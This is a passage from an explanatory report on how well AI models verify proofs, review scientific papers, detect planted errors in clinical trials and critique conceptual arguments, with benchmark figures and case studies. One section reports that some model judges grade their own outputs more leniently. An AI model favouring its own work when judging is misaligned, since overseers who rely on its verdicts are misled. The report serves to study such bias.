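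GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps and objected to 6% of the right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44% and objected to 2.5%. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering, caught 14% and objected to 2%. The weaker critics failed mainly by approving nearly everything, which also kept their false objections low.

In the same data, GPT-5 was better at recognizing that a solution was flawed than at finding the first wrong step. Of the 200 solutions, 158 were flawed and 42 were sound. When GPT-5 marked each step, its marks rejected 148 of the flawed solutions and wrongly rejected six sound ones. When the researchers asked it directly for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 99 of the flawed solutions and wrongly rejected nine sound ones. It was better at locating the error when it marked every step and the first one it marked wrong was taken as its answer, so part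 of the difficulty came from how the question was asked.

Hard2Verify is becoming too easy as a test of whether models can find wrong steps. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if any run objected to it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps. It also combined the false objections from all eight runs, so later critics will have to improve mainly by making fewer false objections.

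### Agreement with expert marks

Olympiad examiners mark each proof from 0 to 7, and these marks can be used to check models' verdicts. Naik and colleagues compared six models with human examiners on three collections of AI-written olympiad proofs. A proof counted as correct only if the examiners gave it full marks or, in one collection, simply judged it correct. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on correct and incorrect proofs, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Averaged over three ways of asking for a verdict, scores ranged from 76.6% for a small Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

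The wording of the request made a large difference. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3% when it was told to check strictly step by step, because it then rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model that examines each step in isolation may miss how another part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. Smaller models changed their verdicts more often than larger ones when asked again about the same proof.

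The rate at which a model agrees with examiners can overstate how well it judges proofs. In the data used by *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), only about 30% of proofs earn a pass, so a judge that failed every proof without reading it would agree with the examiners about 71.5% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer measures such as balanced accuracy, or report success on sound and flawed proofs separately.

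Exact marks are less reliable than pass-or-fail verdicts may suggest. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a single mark from Nvidia's Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.56 with human marks on 90 proofs, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Averaging five marks from the same model raised the correlation to 0.73, and adding Gemini as a second judge raised it above 0.8. Gemini 2.5 gave the same proofs 0.34 marks more on average than Gemini 3.1, whose marks were closer to the human ones. Students' marks are therefore hard to compare when they come from different models.

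These judges marked each proof against a rubric derived from a reference solution. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) warns that its method needs both a marking scheme and a reference solution, neither of which exists when a referee reviews a new theorem. For university-level proofs, even human marking takes a lot of expert time. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used more than 1,000 hours of work from 48 experts, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements.

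### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' explanations as well as their verdicts. Experts analysed 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, recording which faults were fatal and which were easy to fix. Models then judged each proof and gave their reasons. Those reasons were compared with the experts' analysis by another model, which agreed with human assessors about 97% of the time. The table's middle column counts only rejections in which the model located and explained the fault as the experts had.

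| Model | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Sound proofs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73% | 55% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 51% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 39% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 gave a bad explanation for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer flawed proofs, but its explanations for those rejections were nearly always right. It mostly failed by approving flawed proofs, which is worse than explaining a rejection badly for someone who takes approval as a sign that a proof is sound.

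If one proof in ten is flawed and the rates in the table hold, about 28% of GPT-5.5's rejections would be correct, compared with 54% of Opus's. GPT-5.5 would still catch nearly twice as many flawed proofs as Opus.

The table probably makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose hard cases, keeping proofs on which an automatic checker gave different verdicts on different attempts. In 94 of 95 false rejections, GPT-5.5 pointed to something real but judged it too strictly, for example by treating a conventional omission or an unimportant choice of notation as a serious error. An author might want to know about some of these, provided the model didn't call them fatal.

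### Errors in research mathematics

Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later admitted to a total of 109 errors. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the errors even after the researchers pooled eight readings of each paper. It also raised several other objections per paper, but some of these may have been correct, since authors may not find or disclose every mistake.

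A smaller test with a better answer key uses 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee AI systems' attempts. The referees reported 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of them in one reading, and 76% of its objections matched a reported error. When the model first rewrote each proof as a set of small blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, it found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched a reported error.

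A critic with these figures is useful when a mathematician will read its objections, since only about one in four is false, but it is poorly suited to certifying proofs because it misses a third or more of the errors. The sample is also tiny, and it is somewhat selective because the researchers dropped proofs on which the referees disagreed and all the proofs from one system that made many errors.

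Model critics have also found mistakes in experts' work. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics questions (*Benchmarks in Leipzig*, 2026). After a human review, Epoch reported errors in 42% of the problems. This suggests that the first warning was justified, though the two figures don't show how many of the AI's objections were right.

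### Do models go easier on their own proofs?

In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, which suggests that they were harder to spot and that Gemini wasn't simply favouring its own work. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, were best at catching Claude's errors.

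Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 model judges favoured their own output, nine were biased against it, and three showed no clear bias. In *K-Bench* (2026), which covers scientific tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but markedly less strict with its own work, even after the researchers adjusted for the other judges' ratings of that work.

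*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) summarises several other studies. One found that when tasks have checkable answers, strong model judges mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are right. Another found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If this preference for predictable text extends to proofs, having a second model check the first may help less than hoped, because both could score a conventional-looking proof highly.

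### Has checking kept pace with proving?

Models have improved very quickly at finding errors in fixed sets of proofs. GPT-4.1 caught 14% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify and GPT-5 caught 79%, though both models came out in 2025. Pandit and colleagues observed that models that are better at solving hard problems also tend to be better critics, and suggested that a model may need a certain level of that ability to check at all.

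The three models also checked their own solutions, and a model usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when writing them. This is weaker evidence than it seems that checking is easier than writing. A model that approved all its own steps would judge correctly exactly the share it had got right, and a model does better than that if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

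More recent models have improved unevenly at writing and checking proofs. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the score for writing doctoral-level proofs in AdvancedMathBench rose from 27 to 49 out of 100. Most of the improvement in checking came from fewer wrongful rejections of sound proofs (down from 33% to 21%). The share of flawed proofs rejected for the right reason rose only from 51% to 55%. The writing and checking scales aren't directly comparable.

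Kong and colleagues also compared eleven models on 31 doctoral-level problems that had scores for both writing and judging proofs. Models that wrote better proofs tended to be better at rejecting flawed ones for the right reason (a rank correlation of 0.78). But they also tended to reject more sound proofs, so the correlation between proof writing and a combined score for rejecting flawed proofs and accepting sound ones was only 0.21. GPT-5.5, the best writer, rejected 47% of the sound proofs.

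Avoiding an error and noticing it also seem to be different skills. Faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure caused 28 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, but these faults were present in 99 of the 112 flawed proofs it wrongly approved. This difference may partly reflect which faults were common in the proofs it was given to check.

Fixed tests also understate how hard the critic's job is becoming. If Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch because it was the weakest of the three generators, mistakes should get harder to find as models improve. But the proofs in Hard2Verify all come from 2025 models, so newer critics can score higher on them each year without getting better at finding mistakes in proofs from the latest models.

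## How good are their reviews of research papers?

Objections to a chemistry or medical paper are often less clear-cut than objections to a proof. A reviewer might say that the sample is too small or the conclusion too strong for the data, and another competent scientist may disagree. Ordinary papers also have no answer key listing their flaws, so anyone testing an AI reviewer needs a substitute for one.

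Many studies judge a model's review by its verdict, checking whether the model recommends acceptance or rejection as the human reviewers did, or gives the paper a similar score. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, explain that this is a poor test because human reviewers often disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

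The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. This is weak agreement, because both committees rejected most papers. Each apparently accepted roughly a quarter, so a program that rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed with either committee about three quarters of the time, about as often as the committees agreed with each other.

A matching verdict also doesn't show that the reviewer found a real flaw. One reviewer may reject a paper because of a fatal error in its statistics, and another because they misread it. Another problem is that models tend to score papers too generously.

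### Rating each objection separately

In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 expert scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 objections to 82 papers, one objection at a time. Of the papers, 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. Most came from *Nature Communications*, and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and the papers' authors had posted their manuscripts before review, so people and models could criticise the same version.

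The human objections came from up to three of the journal's reviewers per paper. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, run programs and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the models couldn't look up the published paper or its reviews, but the models may still have seen them in training. Each AI reviewer could make at most five objections and had to support each one with quotations from the paper, the code or an outside source.

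An expert in the paper's subfield first decided whether each objection was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The expert then rated the significance of each correct objection as 2 (dealing with it would meaningfully improve the paper), 1 (a marginal matter such as a typo) or 0 (better left out of the review). If an objection scored 1 or 2, the expert also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. An objection passed all three tests if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

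The experts also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct objections (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
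| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human. About 14% of GPT-5.2's objections were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the human's. But the AI reviewers' correct objections tended to matter more. In the last column, GPT-5.2 leads the top-rated human by about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20). Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human.

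The comparison is hard on the models in one respect, because each was compared with the best of several human reviewers, chosen after the expert had read their reviews. The evidence column is less fair to the humans, because the models were instructed to supply quotations, while journal reviewers can write "the error bars are missing" without quoting the paper.

### How much depends on the cap of five

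The cap on objections may have helped the AI reviewers, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for them. Human reviews contained 8.8 objections on average and AI reviews 4.2. A reviewer limited to five objections will leave out typos, but a journal reviewer is expected to list them, and each typo listed lowers the share of objections that pass all three tests.

The ranking changes if we compare the number of objections that passed all three tests instead of the share. The top-rated humans made 544 and GPT-5.2 made 259 (an objection counts twice if two experts rated it). An author who received only GPT-5.2's review would have fewer poor objections to read, but also about half as many good ones.

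The experts' judgements of whole reviews are closer to this second picture. They considered GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer's in 49% of cases, and at least as good as the lowest-rated reviewer's in 73%. They considered the other two models' reviews at least as good as the top-rated human's in less than a third of cases.

The ratings are also less reliable than their precision suggests. A second expert independently rated 908 of the objections, and the two experts agreed on correctness for 86% of them. But nearly all the objections were rated correct, and two people who each answered "correct" at random 89% of the time would agree on about 80%. On significance, the experts agreed only 60% of the time, compared with about 42% expected by chance. The AI reviewers' advantage over the best humans comes mainly from the significance ratings, so a different group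 of experts might have found a noticeably larger or smaller advantage.

### Do AI reviewers notice the same things?

Journals ask several people to review a paper partly because each of them notices different problems. Kim and colleagues measured how often reviewers raised the same objection, meaning the same criticism of the same part of a paper. They used GPT-5.4, which had agreed with human labels on 93% of a test set, to compare 65,704 pairs of objections, and adjusted the results for its errors. Objections from different AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for objections from different human reviewers.

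Part of that sevenfold difference is due to the length of the reviews. Suppose two reviewers have three objections in common. If each wrote four objections, 3 of the 16 possible pairs match (19%), but if each wrote nine, only 3 of 81 do (4%). At the average lengths in the study, the reported rates correspond to roughly three or four matches between two AI reviews and two or three between two human ones. The AI reviewers still repeated one another much more, since three or four matches is most of a four-point review.

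A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's objections, about the same as a second human did (26%). All three AI reviewers together raised 46%, compared with about 61% (1 − 0.73³) if each had raised objections independently. Human reviewers would probably fall short of 61% too, because some problems are easier to spot than others, but the first AI reviewer clearly adds more than the second or third.

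Together, the three models criticised 83% of the parts of papers that human reviewers had criticised, but often for a different reason.

Of the AI objections, 26% had not been raised by any human reviewer. These were correct about as often as the rest (82% against 84%), and 48% of them passed all three tests. So about one AI objection in eight was a good, serious point that every human reviewer of the paper had missed. That is a modest number, roughly one for every two AI reviews.

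### Objections that a specialist would not make

Kim and colleagues sorted the experts' 260 written complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 kinds. The most common, made 54 times, was that the AI reviewer treated normal practice in a field as a fault. For example, GPT-5.2's review of a particle physics paper included the objection that the authors had not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce their analysis. This was true, but the experiment was at CERN, where such material normally stays within the collaboration, and the expert called the objection irrelevant. Another 46 complaints were about demands that were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper.

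In 37 comments, experts noted that the AI reviewer had said something was missing from the paper when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles in polluted regions. But the paper devotes an equation and several lines of text to correcting it. Kim and colleagues think such mistakes happen because a model that has read many long files has to summarise them to save space, and loses details.

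Experts also complained that the three AI reviewers repeated one another (28 comments) and that their objections were vague or wordy, with no clear recommendation (24). In nine comments, experts pointed out that an AI reviewer had cited evidence that appeared only after the manuscript, which a human reviewer could hardly have done.

The equation in the air pollution paper is enough to reject the false objection in seconds. Anyone outside particle physics would find the objection about CERN harder to dismiss, because every statement in it is accurate. An editor from another field, or a student, might take it seriously. Filtering a red team's reports, as Tao requires, therefore takes knowledge of the particular subfield as well as general competence.

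Of the 132 comments on strengths, the largest group (45) praised the AI reviewers' attention to statistics and methods, and 28 praised them for reading the authors' code. In a paper on using neural networks to describe electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 found that the formula in the text contradicted the written algorithm on how the method treated electrons of opposite spin, and it used the code to show why this mattered. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert who rated the objection was impressed, and admitted to seldom reading code because it takes too long. Much of what the models add seems to come from doing time-consuming checks like this one.

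### Newer models on the same papers

Kim and colleagues turned 78 of the papers into a benchmark called PeerReview Bench, so that testing each new model wouldn't take another 469 hours of expert work. A model judges whether each of an AI reviewer's objections passes all three tests, and precision is the share that do. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' best objections that the AI reviewer also raises.

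| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | Objections per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 32% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 27% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 38% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71% | 39% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53% | 38% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 14% | 3.3 |

The newer version in each pair was not clearly the better reviewer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer objections than their predecessors, which raised their precision but lowered their recall.

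The precision figures are probably too high. The model judge passed 89% of GPT-5.2's objections, but the human experts had passed only 60%. The benchmark leaves out four of the papers, but that can't explain a difference of 29 points. In Kim and colleagues' tests, model judges agreed with experts on single ratings about as often as experts agreed with each other, but a judge can evidently do that and still be far too lenient overall.

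The recall figures look low but may be respectable, because they are measured against the objections that particular people happened to raise, and one human reviewer raises only about a quarter of another's objections.

The effect of raising the cap on objections varied by system. The team's own public reviewing tool, running GPT-5.4 with a limit of 15, averaged 7.4 objections per paper and reached 42% recall without losing precision. Another tool, running Claude Opus 4.7 with no limit, averaged 18.6. Its recall was 41%, barely higher than with five objections, and its precision fell from 71% to 58%.

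### Planted errors in clinical trials

Researchers can test how well reviewers find errors by planting known ones in a manuscript. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California published the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. It extends a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read three clinical trial reports without knowing that the reports contained deliberate errors, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek Interia, the human reviewers found 27% of the errors, while the best of 15 language models, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% and the weakest found more than half.

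The models could have read about the 2008 manuscripts in training, so the team also tested them, without internet access, on 58 trials published in 2026, most of which appeared after the models' training had ended. These papers contained the same 14 types of error as the older set, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. The best score was 99%. Anthropic makes both judges and the top-scoring model, but a fixed key leaves little room for favouritism.

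These results measure only recall, because a fixed answer key can't be used to score objections to anything that isn't on it. The team also tested the models on control manuscripts without planted errors, and the models reported faults in 14% to 29% of those cases. Some of the reported faults may have been real. The models' most frequent complaint about unaltered papers, including some from leading medical journals, was that the conclusions went beyond the results, which is sometimes true of published trials.

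The comparison with human reviewers favors the models. Nobody asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found one bad enough to justify rejection. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison slightly unfair for this reason, since a language model keeps searching. The models could also draw on standards for running trials that were not yet in general use in 2008. Shah ran a similar test of human reviewers, planting errors of differing subtlety in three papers to see whether reviewers at major AI conferences would notice them (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2025).

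Even so, human reviewers miss many serious errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment, probably the same one, in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine serious errors, and nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none. An incomplete review may still be enough for an editor to reject a paper, since that may take only one fatal flaw, but it doesn't tell the author everything that needs fixing.

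The models' success is surprising given an earlier result. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on the standard checklist for reporting clinical trials. It concluded that they could recognise well-reported items but could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in method. Better models probably explain part of the difference. But the tasks also differed, and Rust's 14 types of error are the kind that courses and guidelines on clinical trials warn against.

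That also helps explain why recall was 96% on planted errors but less than 40% on PeerReview Bench. A clinical trial follows strict rules, and a model that knows them can check for each violation in turn. The human objections to the *Nature* papers weren't based on a list of rules like that, and many were matters of judgement.

### Judging reviews without reading the papers

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University run rapidPeer, which pays scholars to review drafts before their authors submit them to journals. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 of its human reviews, covering 124 papers from 2019 to 2026, and paired each with a review written by a Claude Opus model. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews in each pair and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgements. King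 said he and Worthington had expected the study to justify human reviewing.

GPT-5.5's perfect score is weak evidence, because model judges tend to favor long and predictable text. The editors' verdict is stronger evidence, but it covers only ten pairs. If AI reviews were really better in 80% of cases, they would still be better in all ten pairs about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so even a unanimous result would not show that they are nearly always better.

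The political scientist Musgrave makes a more damaging criticism: the judges never saw the papers, so they could tell which review was better written and more complete, but not which was right about the paper. He adds that King and Worthington didn't test whether the judges preferred the AI reviews for their form or their substance. The study also scored the reviews against a list of criteria, whereas a good human reviewer concentrates on the few points that matter most. Musgrave had Claude Opus 5.5 review the study, and it raised much the same objections.

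The problem is serious because Kim and colleagues found AI reviewers weakest on correctness. Claude's objection to the air pollution paper was specific, relevant to the field and supported by a quotation, so it would probably have impressed a judge who hadn't read the paper. Only someone with the manuscript could see that it was false. Experts who had the manuscripts judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in about half of cases, far below King and Worthington's 87% and 100%. Newer models and the quality of the human reviewers may explain some of the gap.

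King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews. Authors would submit their paper with an AI review, generated from the journal's official prompt, and their reply to it. The editor would use these to decide whether to accept the paper, and would ask for another AI or human review if necessary. King and Worthington warn that this could make research more uniform, because AI tends towards conventional ideas. The overlap between AI reviewers adds to this concern, because there is a fair chance that a second model will miss a fault that the first one missed.

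### AI reviews at conferences

AAAI, another large conference for AI researchers, gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Each AI review was clearly labelled, had no score, and accompanied at least two human reviews. Generating them all took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

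The system read each paper in five passes, one each for story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check the mathematics and experiments, and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. On papers with planted errors, this procedure found substantially more of the errors than simply asking for a review did.

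Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses about the human and AI reviews, rating statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine measures, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and in raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents rated them worse on the other three, finding them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Kim and colleagues found much the same when they examined far fewer papers much more closely, except that their experts rated the AI reviewers' correct objections as more significant than the human reviewers'.

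The survey has obvious weaknesses because participation was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from AI. Authors were more favourable than committee members, but they gave only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers.

Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper, so the AI reviews may have done little to improve decisions, though they could still have helped authors improve their papers.

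Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors comments on their papers before they submitted them to ICML, a third big AI conference. In a survey of 733 authors, 35% said the tool found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said it led them to run more experiments, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. This is close to the use Tao recommends, but we can't tell from their answers how many false objections they had to discard or how many errors the tool missed.

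### Searching the published literature for errors

Because AI reviews are cheap, researchers have also begun running them on published papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on papers from NeurIPS and other AI venues. The average number of errors it found in a NeurIPS paper rose 55%, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. According to Inc. Russia, the count covers mistakes in formulas, calculations and numbers, and excludes matters of judgement such as novelty and significance.

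The checker's count includes some false objections and omits the errors it missed. The increase is more reliable than the totals, because the checker should make the same kinds of mistake every year. But the increase doesn't prove that authors have become more careless. If papers now contain more formulas and tables than in 2021, they will contain more errors even when authors are just as careful.

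In a more ambitious kind of check, AI agents from SAI Labs tried to reproduce the results of 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML in 2026. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34, and more than 80% in only eight. These figures are a lower limit on how much of the work is reproducible, because an agent may fail where a skilled person would succeed.

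The model is sometimes right when an expert assumes it is wrong. The chemist Sebastian Pios used AI to predict the boiling points of molecules, and some predictions disagreed with a reference database that chemists have used for about 75 years. He blamed the AI until he checked the original publications, which showed that the database was wrong.

An astrophysics project in November 2026 went less well. Its organisers announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. The computer scientist Durrett (2026) points out in *In defense of astrophysics* that the project had screened about 50,000 papers, but mostly for superficial signs such as plagiarism and chatbot text. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers.

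Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. In one, about a 2015 study of how the chemical make-up of galaxies relates to their mass, Claude objected that the simulations matched observations only because the authors had mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the authors had described the match generously, but that the evidence supported them and there was no error. Claude's proposed correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because they know individual calibrations are uncertain. Claude was much newer than the models in Kim's study, but it made the mistake experts there complained of most often, treating a field's normal practice as a fault.

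Torrey checked too few of the 872 objections to establish what share are false. But the organisers published the list without filtering it first, and left the filtering that Tao's advice depends on to astronomers who hadn't asked for the review.

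## How well do they criticise arguments that have no agreed answer?

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls questions conceptual when nobody has access to the right answer or an accepted method of finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. How much freedom a government may restrict for the sake of equality is one such question, since no measurement will settle it. Torrey's disagreement with Claude is not, because astronomers could in principle settle it by measuring more galaxies.

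They think it is still possible to test a critic, because arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that this sometimes means harming one person to save several, which strikes many people as wrong. He could also object that the theory breaks down if the amount of well-being is infinite. Alice's supporters and opponents can agree that the objection about harm is more central to her view, and that the objection about infinity is hard to dispute but nearly irrelevant if she was only talking about finite cases.

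### Scoring an objection without an answer key

Fallacy tests come closest to having agreed answers. Researchers collect or write texts containing named errors, such as circular reasoning, and ask models to identify them. Cooper and colleagues mention one such dataset from 2022, whose harder part is about climate change. These tests are easy to mark, but many bad arguments commit no named fallacy. A critic can also recognise the standard fallacies without understanding the subject.

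Another approach uses critical questions, which argumentation theorists list for each type of everyday argument. In 2025, research teams competed in a shared task to get models to generate them. If a council argues for a bus lane because its transport adviser recommends one, the standard questions include whether the adviser is an expert on traffic, whether other experts agree, and whether the adviser stands to gain. These questions suit any argument from expert opinion, so asking them shows only that the model recognised the type. A model has to think about the specific proposal to ask whether the adviser's forecast included the cars that would move to side streets.

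Researchers also compare models' ratings of argument quality with people's. *Are LLMs Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, 2024) covered 304 arguments, rated on 15 dimensions of quality by three experts, 108 undergraduates and models of the time. Such studies with older models gave mixed results. They are also weak evidence of how well models criticise arguments, because the dimensions include emotional appeal and arrangement, and an objection can be moving and well arranged but wrong.

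Changing the author's mind is an imperfect test of an objection's quality, because people sometimes give up good arguments because of a slick reply or keep bad ones after a decisive refutation. This problem is worse in studies of how persuasive models are, which have mostly used non-experts.

Cooper and colleagues therefore had experts rate objections on a detailed scale. Centrality measures how much weaker the argument would be if the claims under attack were false. Strength measures how far the objection refutes those claims. Both run from 0 to 1, and multiplying them gives the fraction by which the objection should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the argument convincing. For example, suppose an argument gives two independent reasons, each 50% likely to be true and each enough to establish the conclusion. The conclusion is then 75% likely to be true. Refuting one reason lowers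 that to 50%, a reduction of one third, so an objection to that reason has a centrality of only about 0.33, even if it refutes the reason completely.

The experts also rate whether the objection's statements are true, whether it is clear, how much of it is padding, and whether it sticks to one issue. They then give an overall rating, which starts from the product and takes these other qualities into account. The bare complaint that the author hasn't justified the claims generally gets a strength of zero. So does the remark that a policy might have unspecified drawbacks, because anyone who supports a policy already knows that.

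### A stock objection and a specific one

The dataset includes a short argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's novels. The argument is supposed to show that facts alone can establish a moral obligation, which many philosophers deny.

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

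Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, which both seem to describe facts, one about what a person believes and the other about how accurate her beliefs are.

The usual objection to any argument of this type is that one of the premises already contains a moral claim. A critic might point to the word "ought" in line 1, but that line only reports a belief. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

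A better objection is that line 2 already makes a moral claim, even though it doesn't contain the word "ought". If Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, then to say that all her beliefs are true is partly to say that he ought to marry Madeline. Someone who denies all obligations therefore can't accept line 2 once they have accepted line 1.

Three experts gave the objection about line 1 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the one about line 2 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, gave the objection about line 1 a score of 0.9. Its stated reason was that smuggling in an "ought" this way is a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

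The objection about line 1 is easy to produce because the critic only has to recognise the type of argument and look for the word "ought". A language model is also likely to write it, since the same reply presumably follows many similar arguments in its training text. To find the objection about line 2, a critic has to ask who could accept each premise and notice that the answer for line 2 depends on line 1.

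The specific objection is also more useful to the author because it identifies the line that needs work. Anyone defending an argument like this has probably prepared a reply to the stock objection. The stock objection can still be correct, though. Suppose someone argues that Bertie promised to marry Madeline, that people ought to keep their promises, and that he therefore ought to marry her. If they claim to have used only facts, the stock objection is right. A critic who raises it every time will sometimes be right, so it is hard to tell from a few good results whether the critic has understood the argument.

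### How far the experts agree

Another argument in the dataset is that every residential district should match the country's ethnic mix, and that the state should move households, with compensation, if housing quotas fail. The objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, which planners should not override. Four experts gave this objection overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about whether someone who proposes compulsory relocation would already have considered it. The same objection could be made to any scheme of forced relocation, so even experts may find it hard to judge how much a stock objection is worth.

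Most disagreements were smaller. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the objections, and other researchers independently rated some of them. The table shows the average difference between their ratings, or GPT-5's, and her first ratings of the same objections. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and the overall rating normally counts for half.

| Second rater | Objections rated by both | Second rater's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
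|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 was further from Cooper than any of the three people were, but not by much. It was the best model available when the team ran this test in 2025.

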